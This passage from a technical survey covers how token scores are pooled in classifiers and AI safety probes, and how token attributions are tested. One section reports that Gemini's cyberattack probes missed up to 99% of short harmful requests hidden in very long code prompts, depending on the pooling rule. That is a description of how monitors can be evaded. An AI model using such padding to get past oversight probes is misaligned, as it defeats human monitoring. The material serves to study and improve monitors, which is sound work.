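|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, in real conversations | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
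| Deception, in role-play | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| Agreement with a user's false belief, in arithmetic | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

In the arithmetic data, honest and sycophantic replies follow the same template and differ only in the answer at the end. Averaging mixes that difference with many uninformative tokens. Attention can learn to put more weight on the answer token, which received 38% of the weight in one example. A simpler probe, which uses the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, scored even higher with the last token (0.879) but only 0.802 with the mean.

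Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the last token much more competitive. They tested three models from different families on whether answers were true and whether reviews were positive. For truthfulness, the last token gave an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.969, depending on the model. The mean was 0.007 to 0.016 lower, and the maximum was 0.051 to 0.101 lower. For sentiment, the last token gave 0.968 to 0.983. The mean was 0.006 to 0.015 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The maximum was 0.043 to 0.078 lower.

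The comparison was less fair to the maximum than to the mean, because Sadeghi and Becker fitted a new vector for the mean but reused the one fitted to last-token hidden states for the maximum. As they acknowledge, the result shows that this vector transfers badly to other positions, and a vector fitted to all positions might do better. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) took the maximum of each hidden-state component and found that this rule was best for detecting social and governance topics, while the last token was best for environmental ones.

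### One high score in a longer text

Suppose one token scores 10 and all the others score 0. The table shows the pooled score as the text gets longer.

| Rule | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Softmax-weighted, φ = 5 | 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
| Softmax-weighted, φ = 1 | about 10 | 9.6 | 1.8 |
| Rolling window of 10 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 10 |

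(The last-token rule gives 10 if the high score comes last and 0 otherwise, whatever the length.)

At 10 tokens, the mean and the rolling window are the same calculation, and the softmax rule with φ = 1 differs from the maximum by only 0.004. At 100,000 tokens, the window's score is 10,000 times the mean, and the maximum is more than five times the softmax average. Someone who tested these classifiers only on short texts could not tell which rule each one used, but could quickly find out by varying the length.

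The softmax average falls because the zero-scoring tokens also get some weight. With φ = 1, the high-scoring token gets e¹⁰, or about 22,026, times as much weight as each of the others, so it outweighs 999 of them combined but not 99,999. McKenzie and colleagues used φ = 5, which reduces the ratio to e², or about 7.4. For scores of this size, their softmax rule behaves much like the mean in long texts.

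An attention probe can give the decisive token a larger weight, but the attention score that token needs also rises with the length of the text. If all the other tokens have attention scores of 0, the decisive token needs a score of 2.2 to get half the weight in a 10-token text, 6.9 in a 1,000-token text and 11.5 in a 100,000-token text. Training only on short texts does little to teach a probe such a large gap in scores.

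The maximum has the opposite weakness, because each extra token is another chance for a stray high score. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, independently of the rest. The probability of a false alarm is then 0.01% for 10 tokens, 1% for 1,000 and 63% for 100,000.

### Texts of nearly a million tokens

Google's researchers ran into both problems when they built monitors for Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes, and set all the decision thresholds, on short texts. They then tested the probes on prompts filled with computer code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the harmful ones contained a short request before, after or between the blocks of code.

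| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum in training and in use | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
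| Attention, with long texts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

(Except for the mean and the moving average, these probes first pass each hidden state through a small network, and they add up the results from several sets of token scores.)

Miss rates range from 8% to 15% on short attacks and from 0% to 99% on long ones. The second and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of the pooling rule, because the two probes have the same design and training and differ only in how they pool scores afterwards. On long texts, the probe using attention missed 88% of attacks and raised no false alarms, while the probe using the maximum missed no attacks but flagged 44% of harmless texts. Attention triggered too rarely on long texts in Kramár and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it "suffers from overtriggering" on such texts.

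These error rates depend on thresholds chosen for short texts. If all pooled scores fall as texts get longer, an attack can fall below the threshold and still score higher than a harmless text of the same length. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it might have shown a smaller decline. The long texts also consisted mostly of code, so length was not the only change.

Among the probes in the table trained only on short texts, the one with 10-token windows best balanced the two kinds of error. In each window, a high-scoring token shares weight with only nine others, however long the text is. An ordinary attention probe did about as well when long texts were added to its training data, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

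In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue that softmax and maximum pooling cause false alarms by letting a few technical terms decide the verdict in harmless conversations about biology or chemistry. Their probe averages the scores in every 16-token window and then averages the eight highest results, so several windows have to support a positive verdict. Combined with a training penalty on uneven scores in harmless texts, this increased the share of harmful conversations detected by 36% relative to strong earlier probes, with false alarms held at 1%. On more general texts, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, the probe did up to 1.4% worse than the best alternative.

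However, a single token can account for all eight required windows, because neighbouring windows overlap. For example, a token that scores 10 among zeros belongs to up to 16 windows, each with a mean of 0.625. The rule reduces the effect of isolated high scores but does not eliminate it, which may be why the training penalty is useful.

### What a heat map of token scores shows

For most of these probes, a heat map can show each token's exact contribution to the pooled score, with no estimation. The contribution is sⱼ/n under the mean rule and wⱼsⱼ under the two weighted rules, and these sum to the score.

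The developer still has to decide which quantity to display. McKenzie and colleagues show two for each token in their attention probe. The attention score sets the token's weight, and the "concept score" indicates high or low stakes. In one message about money laundering, "money" and "launder" scored high on both, and the probe classified the message as high-stakes. In another message, "jammer" had a high concept score, but "research" and "purposes" had the highest attention scores, and the probe classified the message as low-stakes. A heat map of concept scores alone would have highlighted "jammer", which did not decide the outcome.

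The maximum rule gives one token all the credit, even if another scores almost as high. If the two highest scores are 10 and 9.9, removing the 10 from the calculation lowers the result by only 0.1.

These contributions all come from hidden states, which also contain information from earlier words. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes this information as compressed and filtered, so pooling several positions can recover evidence that no single one retains. Bajwa and Poesio's deception data show how much a token's score can depend on words elsewhere. In each training pair, the assistant begins the same factual statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", after an instruction that describes it as either honest or deceptive. The mean-pooled probe reads only the statement's tokens, which are identical in both versions, yet it separated the two versions perfectly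 on held-out pairs.

The heat map for such a pair colours the same words differently because of words in the instruction, which the probe doesn't score and the heat map leaves uncoloured. The displayed contributions still sum correctly to the verdict, but a reader would find no signs of deception in the highlighted words.

Deleting a word and running the language model again tests how the word itself affects the classifier's output. McKenzie and colleagues tried this on a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". Their probe classified the message as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed "emergency".

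### Learning token labels from text labels

A probe's training labels mark which texts are positive but not which tokens made them so. Multiple instance learning deals with this kind of problem, in which labels apply to groups of items. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) describes the standard version, in which a group is positive if it contains at least one positive item. Each item has a true label, but only the group's label is available during training.

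A classifier can label groups well while labelling their items badly, because, as *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) points out, it only has to recognise some of the positive items to recognise a positive group. In Ilse and colleagues' study of colon tissue images, the items were small patches, and a group was positive if any patch contained an epithelial cell. A classifier that scored each patch tended to select only a few of the positive ones. Their attention model's heat map largely matched the known cell labels in the examples they show, but attention doesn't reliably match item labels. In another study of medical images, *Sm* (2024), one attention-based method designed for group-level accuracy gave high attention to both positive and negative items.

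Learning is easier if the items in each group are independent, because the learner can then give every item its group's label. All the items from negative groups get the correct label, and the only errors are negative items in positive groups. Independence makes these errors random, so every kind of negative item is equally likely to be mislabelled. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) credits this reduction to Blum and Kalai.

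Learning from group labels can be much harder when the items are not independent. Some classifiers accept an item if each of its features falls within a learned range. *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* (2008) reports that these can be learned efficiently from group labels when the items are independent, but that learning them is NP-hard otherwise. Words in a text are not independent, and their hidden states are even less so.

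Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, proved a result that doesn't need independence. They wanted to find the first mistake in a language model's solution to a mathematical problem, using only the information that the final answer was right or wrong. Their classifier assigns each step a probability of error, and softmax weighting pools the probabilities. They proved that the true item labels are the unique way to minimise the expected training loss (ignoring items that practically never occur), under these conditions:

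- A group is positive exactly when it contains a positive item.
- There is a limit on the size of groups.
- No set of negative items is more than M times as likely to appear in positive groups as in negative ones, for some fixed number M.
- The softmax temperature is low enough.

The third condition excludes misleading coincidences. If every harmful training text contains the word "please" and no harmless text does, a probe that scores "please" high and everything else low labels every text correctly. Text labels alone cannot show that the probe has learned the wrong word, however much training data of this kind there is. Adding harmless texts that contain "please" would correct the mistake.

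Length matters again because of the temperature condition. If one item has a probability of 1 and the rest have 0, a pooled value of 0.99 requires a temperature of about 0.15 for 10 items, 0.09 for 1,000 and 0.06 for 100,000. But a very low temperature concentrates the training signal on one item, so the classifier may learn little about other positive items in the same group. In one of Jia and colleagues' experiments, a temperature of 0.2 worked better than higher or lower values. At that temperature, the method also outperformed the other pooling methods they tried and performed almost as well as a model trained with a label for every step.

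When Jia and colleagues used the maximum instead, the classifier soon made meaningful predictions only at the final step and gave a trivial value at every other step. The hidden state at the final step can draw on the whole solution, so it is enough to predict whether the answer is right. Text probes can take the same shortcut. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the last token alone gave an AUROC of at least 0.957, so a probe could classify texts well even if its scores at all earlier tokens were uninformative.

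*LadderMIL* (2025) restates the general condition that item labels are learnable only if information from outside an item adds no labelling rules that the item alone could not support. Because of this mixing, hidden states seem to break the condition when the item is supposed to be a word, as the identical statements about Pluto illustrate.

Multiple instance learning also assumes that each item has a true label. People can check whether a step in a mathematical solution is wrong, and they can point to the harmful request in a million tokens of code, although that request is a passage and not a single token. But McKenzie and colleagues think that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens. Such a conversation may have no "high-stakes token" for a probe to find. If so, the probe's token scores are only intermediate values in a calculation about the whole text.

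## Tests against planted answers and token removal

Researchers can't directly check a heat map of token attributions, because nobody knows which tokens an ordinary classifier used. They can instead plant a rule in the training data, so that part of the correct answer is known, or remove the highlighted tokens and see how the output changes. For a few tasks, they can also compare the attributions with a mechanism already traced inside the network.

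### Planting a shortcut

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) examines which attribution methods would help a developer find a shortcut, a simple rule that works on the training data but not in general. For example, earlier researchers had found that sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Attributions can be hard to use for this purpose because methods can disagree. In one film-review sentence, the token "eastwood" scored highest under plain gradients and lowest under LIME.

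Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a rule based on artificial tokens that never occur in the real data. For example, #0 means class 0 and #1 means class 1.
2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and label the copies according to the rule. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
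4. Test both on new texts that all contain the planted tokens. The first classifier should be right almost every time, and the second only half the time.
5. Apply attribution methods to the first classifier and check whether the planted tokens rank highest.

Besides the single-token rule, they used two rules involving a pair of tokens. Under the "token in context" rule, #0 and #1 determine the class only if a third artificial token is also present. Under the "ordered pair" rule, #0 before #1 means class 0, and the reverse order means class 1. For these rules, they also added one of the tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the token would not be informative by itself.

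They trained LSTM and BERT classifiers on SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. Classifiers trained with a planted rule scored at least 99.7% on the planted test texts, compared with 50% for those trained without one. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

The table gives precision, the share of planted tokens that a method ranks first (for the single-token rule) or in the top two (for the others). "Gradient length" is the length of the gradient vector at a token's embedding. The two LSTM columns for integrated gradients (IG) differ only in the baseline, which is either all zeros or a symbol for unknown words. The BERT column uses BERT's mask token as the baseline. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

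| Dataset and rule | LSTM, gradient length | LSTM, gradient × input | LSTM, IG (zeros) | LSTM, IG (unknown word) | BERT, gradient length | BERT, IG (mask) | BERT, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
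| IMDB, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

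For BERT, gradient length is the best or nearly the best choice everywhere, although some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. For the LSTM, the best choice depends on the task. Among the methods shown, gradient × input does best on ordered pairs in film reviews, while integrated gradients with the unknown-word baseline do best on tokens in context. In toxic comments, integrated gradients with the zero baseline do best on both. A method that does perfectly on the single-token rule can also fail on a slightly harder one, as when gradient × input drops from 1.00 to 0.35 on IMDB.

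Small technical choices matter as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length reduces precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. On toxic comments, a developer who ranks tokens by the vector's length would find all the planted tokens within the top one or two on average, but would have to go 43 to 74 tokens down the list when ranking by the mean of its components. All these results come from a single training run, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

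A low score on the single-token rule is strong evidence against a method, because the classifier could not have reached its accuracy without the planted token. A low score on the token-in-context rule is weaker evidence, because every planted test text contains the context token, and a classifier that ignored it would be right just as often. For such a classifier, a method that correctly ranked only #0 or #1 near the top would score 0.50. Testing the classifier on texts without the context token would show whether it ignores that token.

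A high score on a planted-token test rules out less than a low score does. A program that highlighted every word missing from an English dictionary would find all the planted tokens without using the classifier. The test also ignores the attributions given to ordinary words, so a method could pass and still be wrong about them. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that the results depend on the model and the task, so they do not carry over to the classifier a developer wants to explain.

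### Removing the highlighted words

Removal tests work on any classifier and need no planted tokens. If R is the set of highlighted words and p is the probability of the class predicted for the full text, the two standard measures are

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without R)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(R alone).

Good highlights should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For "superb" in "slow start, superb ending", sufficiency is 0.786 − 0.953 = −0.167. The value is negative because the classifier is more confident given only that word than given the full text.

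To test a full ranking instead of one set of words, DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results. On film reviews, the average comprehensiveness was 0.19 for LIME, 0.14 for gradients, 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random scores. Attention was the most plausible method, meaning that it agreed best with the evidence people had marked, but it was not the most faithful by this measure. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank methods differently. On pairs of sentences, attention did slightly better than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

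*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applies both measures to language models and calls them "disruption" and "recovery". It removes a token by replacing its embedding with zeros.

### Two redundant words

Suppose a classifier gives log odds of 2 to any text that contains "superb" or "brilliant", and −1 to any other text. For "superb acting, brilliant script", the log odds are 2 and the probability is 0.881. Deleting either "superb" or "brilliant" alone changes nothing, because the other remains. Both words therefore have a leave-one-out score of zero, the same as "acting" and "script", but deleting both lowers the probability to 0.269.

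| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 0 |
| superb, brilliant | 0.612 | 0 |
| acting, script | 0 | 0.612 |
| all four | 0.612 | 0 |

Sufficiency distinguishes "superb" from the two irrelevant words, which comprehensiveness cannot do. But "superb" alone passes the sufficiency test, although the highlight leaves out an equally good reason for the verdict. Incomplete highlights and irrelevant ones each fail at least one of the two measures. A highlight that covers the entire text still passes both, so comparisons are fair only between highlights of the same size. Neither measure depends on how the scores vary within the highlighted set, so an attribution that gave "superb" 99% of the credit and "brilliant" 1% would do as well as one that split it equally.

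Madsen and colleagues deal with redundancy by recalculating the attribution after each removal. Once "superb" is removed, "brilliant" gets a leave-one-out score of 0.612 and is removed next. This eventually finds both words, but the resulting list describes a series of shortened texts. On the full text, each word's leave-one-out score is still zero.

### Texts unlike the training data

In these examples, the classifier has a clear rule for every shortened text. But a trained network may have had no training examples with half their words missing, so its output may fall because the input is unusual rather than because important evidence was removed.

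In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) say this objection needs a better argument. For one trained classifier, the cause of the change in output is clear, since only the input changed. In their view, the problem is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the classifier learned from data, but the classifier's response to unfamiliar input depends partly on its random starting values.

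Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words. Replacing the word with a mask token creates an input that never appeared in training, so the training data did not determine the classifier's output for it. Suppose the classifier gives "superb" a probability of 0.95 and the mask token 0.20. The importance of "superb" is the difference, 0.75. Another training run might give the mask token 0.90, which would reduce the importance to 0.05, even though both classifiers had learned the same thing about "superb".

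Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy to see which kinds of removal disturb a classifier least. Telling the network's attention layers to ignore the removed tokens, or replacing them with mask tokens, reduced accuracy least. On SST-2, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than mask tokens did, which is a reason for caution about the zeros in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Filling the gaps with words predicted by a language model often left accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar the altered text is to the classifier, because a fluent replacement can change what a review says.

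Predicted words cause the opposite problem when they are too accurate. Pham and colleagues found that BERT predicted the exact missing word about 49% of the time in film-review sentences, 60% in sentence pairs and 65% in longer reading passages. A test that fills each gap with these predictions may show no change for a word the classifier depends on, so a correct highlight is counted as wrong. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a similar problem with generated text, where comprehensiveness stays limited because language models can supply plausible content from memory after the source sentence is removed.

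In Pham and colleagues' experiments, deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, while deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26. Unfamiliar input is therefore probably a smaller concern for leave-one-out scores than for tests that remove much of the text.

### How a model responds to masking

*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) argues that removal tests measure a model's "sensitivity to iterative masking", a poor basis for comparing models. In one example, a positive review contains the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words". Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", the three words with the highest attribution scores, lowered the probability of "positive" from 99.1% to 71.7%. Masking more words raised the probability again, to 94.8% with only "words" left. Some tests count how many words must be masked before the predicted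 class changes, and they would give this attribution the worst possible score even though it had found the words whose removal mattered most.

Token-removal tests can give very different results for two classifiers that perform almost equally well. On toxic comments, a BERT classifier had an F1 of 90.3 and a classifier based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a different training procedure, had 90.7. Masking words in order of importance failed to change BERT's prediction for 9% of the texts and RoBERTa's for 86%. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment is unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa's stability may therefore be a strength, but it counts as a failure of the explanations in this test.

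Crothers and colleagues still accept removal tests for comparing several attributions of one model. Such comparisons avoid the differences between models, but they still favour attributions computed by removing words in the same way as the test, a bias that Pham and colleagues had demonstrated.

### Training on masked texts

The most direct way to answer the objection that masked texts are unfamiliar to the model is to train the model on them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes this in its definition of faithfulness, whose second condition is that the interventions are valid. For masking, this means that the model saw masked contexts in training.

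Hase and colleagues added a shortened copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This made BERT up to 23 percentage points more accurate on shortened texts and almost eliminated the differences between methods of removing tokens. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

It also changed the results of the removal tests. The table gives comprehensiveness, multiplied by 100, for sentence pairs (SNLI) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). Random search tries up to 1,000 random selections of words and keeps the best-scoring one. Parallel local search starts from ten random selections and improves them by swapping words.

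| Method | SNLI, ordinary training | SNLI, with shortened texts | BoolQ, ordinary training | BoolQ, with shortened texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 34.0 | 43.2 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| LIME | 82.2 | 75.3 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Random search | 87.4 | 84.6 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Parallel local search | 88.0 | 86.2 | 72.8 | 47.8 |

Most scores fell, in some cases by nearly half. Hase and colleagues argue that when shortened texts are unfamiliar to a classifier, it is easy to find a selection of words that pushes the output to an extreme. A high score from an ordinary classifier may then reflect a weakness of the classifier more than the quality of the highlights. The scores may also have fallen because the new classifiers had learned to classify texts from whatever words remained. Either way, the scores describe the new classifier, so a developer who wants to rely on them has to deploy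 that one.

Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, although it only looks for selections that score well on the test and uses no theory of what an explanation should be. The paper's supplement reports that, on sentences short enough to try every selection, the best possible comprehensiveness for ordinary classifiers was 56.3. Parallel local search matched this almost exactly, and LIME reached 52.4. Trying every selection soon becomes impossible as texts get longer, so it is unknown how far the scores on long texts are from the maximum.

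Madsen and colleagues masked between 0% and 100% of the tokens in half of each training batch. RoBERTa trained this way lost no accuracy on any of 16 datasets, apart from some unstable runs on two artificial tasks. They also tested whether masked texts were familiar to the network by comparing its internal vectors for those texts with its vectors for masked validation texts. Only the classifiers trained with masking consistently passed. Passing doesn't prove that the texts are familiar, because the test can detect a difference but can't establish that there is none.

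They then masked the highest-scoring tokens in steps and compared the drop in performance with the drop from random masking. The table gives the area between the two curves for SST-2, in percent. A negative value means the attribution did worse than random masking.

| Method | With signs | Signs ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |
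| Beam search | 56.4 | – |

The test can reject an attribution that is no better than random, such as signed gradient × input here. The ranking of the top methods is less informative because leave-one-out also scores words by masking them, and beam search looks directly for the masking order that does the most damage. Signs matter so much because masking only the words that support a class can make the classifier predict the other class, which hurts performance more than removing all the evidence.

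An alternative is to train a new classifier on texts without the highlighted words, as Pham and colleagues did with SST-2. Accuracy was 67.9% when they removed the 30% of words with the highest leave-one-out scores, and 85.6% when they removed a random 30%. This shows that the highlighted words contained useful evidence. But Madsen and colleagues object that the new classifier is not the one in use, that the choice of removed words can leak the correct label, and that training many classifiers takes a lot of computation.

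### Better scores for the same highlights

Training with masked texts helps when a classifier handles them badly by accident, but it doesn't stop a developer from deliberately inflating the scores. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) put a second network in front of a classifier to recognise whether an input was a full text, a set of highlighted words or the text left after removing those words. The system sent full texts to the original classifier. It reported a probability of 1 for the original class when given only the highlighted words, and 0 when given the remaining text.

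Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. Adding comprehensiveness then gives p(R alone) − p(text without R), which cannot exceed 1. On film reviews, their system raised the average sum from 0.14 to 0.78 without changing the predictions or highlights for full texts. Randomly chosen highlights reached 0.77 with the system, compared with 0.37 for LIME's highlights without it.

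The scores accurately describe how the combined system responds to removal, but they don't show how it processes a full text, which is what the highlights are supposed to explain. Hsia and colleagues also used highlights that merely encoded the predicted class and got the best possible scores on EVAL-X, a test that uses a separate model trained on masked texts. Removal tests are therefore more trustworthy when developers use them to check their own classifiers than when the scores decide a competition or an audit.

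### Two occurrences of one name

A traced mechanism gives a more detailed prediction than a planted token or a removal test. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) used one from GPT-2 small, a language model that predicts the next word. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should answer "Alice". In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that perform this task. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its value from a different prompt and measured the effect. Some heads detect that "Bob" is repeated, others use this to suppress "Bob" as an answer, and others copy the remaining name.

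If this account is right, the second "Bob" should give less support to the answer "Bob" than the first one does, although the word is the same. Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts with their own method, UNPACK, and three other methods. UNPACK fixes the attention weights and activations at their values for the given text, then passes credit backward from the output to the input tokens. For comparison, they used prompts with three different names, where the model has no repeated name to suppress. The table gives each token's support as a percentage of the total positive credit.

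| Method | First "Bob", for "Bob" | Second "Bob", for "Bob" | Unrepeated name in the second position, for itself | Unrepeated name in the second position, for another name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 22.2 | 7.3 | 23.9 | 8.7 |
| AttnLRP | 43.7 | 2.1 | 54.5 | −4.3 |
| CP-LRP | 51.9 | 26.2 | 73.9 | 2.5 |
| Information Flow Routes | 11.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

All four methods give the second "Bob" less credit than the first. The last two columns help rule out position as the reason. Under UNPACK, an unrepeated name in the same place gives 23.9% support to itself and 8.7% to an unrelated name. The repeated "Bob" gets 7.3%, so the suppression cancels all the support a name normally gives itself. AttnLRP shows about 89% of this effect and CP-LRP about 67%. These figures don't show which method is most accurate, because the traced mechanism predicts the direction of the difference but not its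 size.

The comparison can rule out an attribution that scores a word the same way wherever it occurs. Without the control prompts, Information Flow Routes would pass because it gives the two occurrences different credit. But its scores don't depend on which answer the analyst asks about, so they can't show whether a token supports "Bob" or "Alice". The method also did almost as well as UNPACK on a removal test with 300 ordinary sentences. The area between the curves for removing the least and most important tokens first was 0.084 for Information Flow Routes, 0.085 for UNPACK and −0.001 for random rankings. So an attribution can pass a removal test by finding influential tokens, even if it doesn't show what they are evidence for.

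Credit can also differ from causal effect inside the network. Components in GPT-2's first layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained a repeated name, so Chen and colleagues suspect these components act like a constant added to every calculation. The heads that Wang and colleagues identified in the middle layers appeared much less often among the main sources of credit when no name was repeated. Only comparing the two kinds of prompt revealed this difference. Chen and colleagues had no suitable comparison prompts for another task with a traced mechanism, in which the model completes a sentence about a war with an end year later than the start year.

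## Extra queries and model constraints that make token roles recoverable

Tests with planted shortcuts or removed words check an attribution after a method has produced it. An analyst can also narrow the possible attributions beforehand, by assuming a rule for how the classifier combines tokens and running the classifier on enough short texts to solve for every unknown in that rule. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a surrogate model called SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model).

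SLALOM describes each token with two numbers. The token's value, v, is the log odds of a text that contains only that token. Its importance, s, sets its weight relative to the other tokens. The log odds of a longer text are

F = Σαᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The simple attention network that scored "slow start, superb ending" did the same calculation, but here the analyst fits it to the outputs of another classifier. Giving each word both a value and an importance can express things that a single number cannot. In one film review, for example, "the" had a positive value but so little importance that other words easily outweighed it.

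### Why a repeated word defeats an additive model

LIME fits one additive score per token, and people often read other attributions the same way, expecting the output to fall by a token's score when they remove it. Leemann and colleagues proved that no transformer without position information can behave like this on all texts, unless its output is constant or depends only on the first token. The proof uses a text that repeats one token k times:

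1. All k positions start with the same embedding, so they have the same query, key and value vectors.
2. Their attention scores are therefore equal, and each position gets a weight of 1/k.
3. The attention head averages k copies of one value vector, which gives that vector again, whatever k is.
4. The rest of the layer receives the same input for every k. All positions still hold identical vectors afterwards, so the argument repeats in the next layer.
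5. An additive model with offset b and token score w gives b + kw, which changes with k unless w is zero.

If "perfect" has a score of 1.5 and the offset is zero, an additive model gives 1.5 for one "perfect" and 15 for ten, but the transformer has to give the same output for both.

Letting a word's score depend on its position doesn't fix the additive model. One of the paper's BERT classifiers gave log odds of 2.5 for "perfect", 2.5 for "perfect perfect" and −2.6 for "worst". To match the first two outputs, an additive model must give "perfect" a score of zero in second position. If it also matches the third, it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". BERT gave 0.0, and SLALOM with equal importances predicts −0.05.

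The theorem doesn't strictly cover BERT, which has position information and a [CLS] token. If all attention scores are equal, k copies of a word after [CLS] get a combined weight of k/(k + 1), which reveals k. Later layers could in principle use k to turn the average back into a sum. Leemann and colleagues argue that realistic networks are too small to do this for the enormous number of possible texts. That argument seems weak, because multiplying an average by a length takes only two numbers, however many texts there are.

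Their experiments are more convincing. They trained transformers on artificial texts of about 15 words whose true log odds were additive, then tested them on texts that repeated "perfect" more and more times. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while those of simple networks without attention rose roughly as they should. SHAP values for the transformers were too high in short texts and too low in long ones, as one would expect if more copies share an output that doesn't grow. These results come from ordinary training on one small task, so they don't establish the limit of what a transformer could learn.

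Additive attributions can still be valid for a single text. In "slow start, superb ending", the weight-times-score contributions add up to exactly 1.3. The proof concerns using fixed scores to predict what happens when words are added or removed.

### Three queries for two tokens

Suppose a classifier of SLALOM's form gives log odds of 1.4 for a text made up of tokens a and b. That output alone leaves three unknowns: two values and the weight of a. Two more queries remove the freedom. If a alone gives 2 and b alone gives −1, those are their values. The weight of a in the pair, w, then follows from

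2w − (1 − w) = 1.4, so w = 0.8.

The weights of a and b are 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4, so the importance of a exceeds that of b by log 4, or about 1.39. In general,

w = [F(a, b) − F(b)] / [F(a) − F(b)] and s(a) − s(b) = log[w/(1 − w)].

(The paper's printed formula has the wrong sign, which would make b the more important token.)

Queries can reveal only differences in importance, because adding 10 to both importances multiplies both exponentials by the same factor and leaves the weights unchanged. Leemann and colleagues therefore make the importances unique by requiring them to add up to a constant. If the constant is zero, the importance is 0.69 for a and −0.69 for b. These numbers still can't be compared between separately explained texts. If the text also contained a third token as unimportant as b, the importance of a would become 0.92, even though the classifier had not changed.

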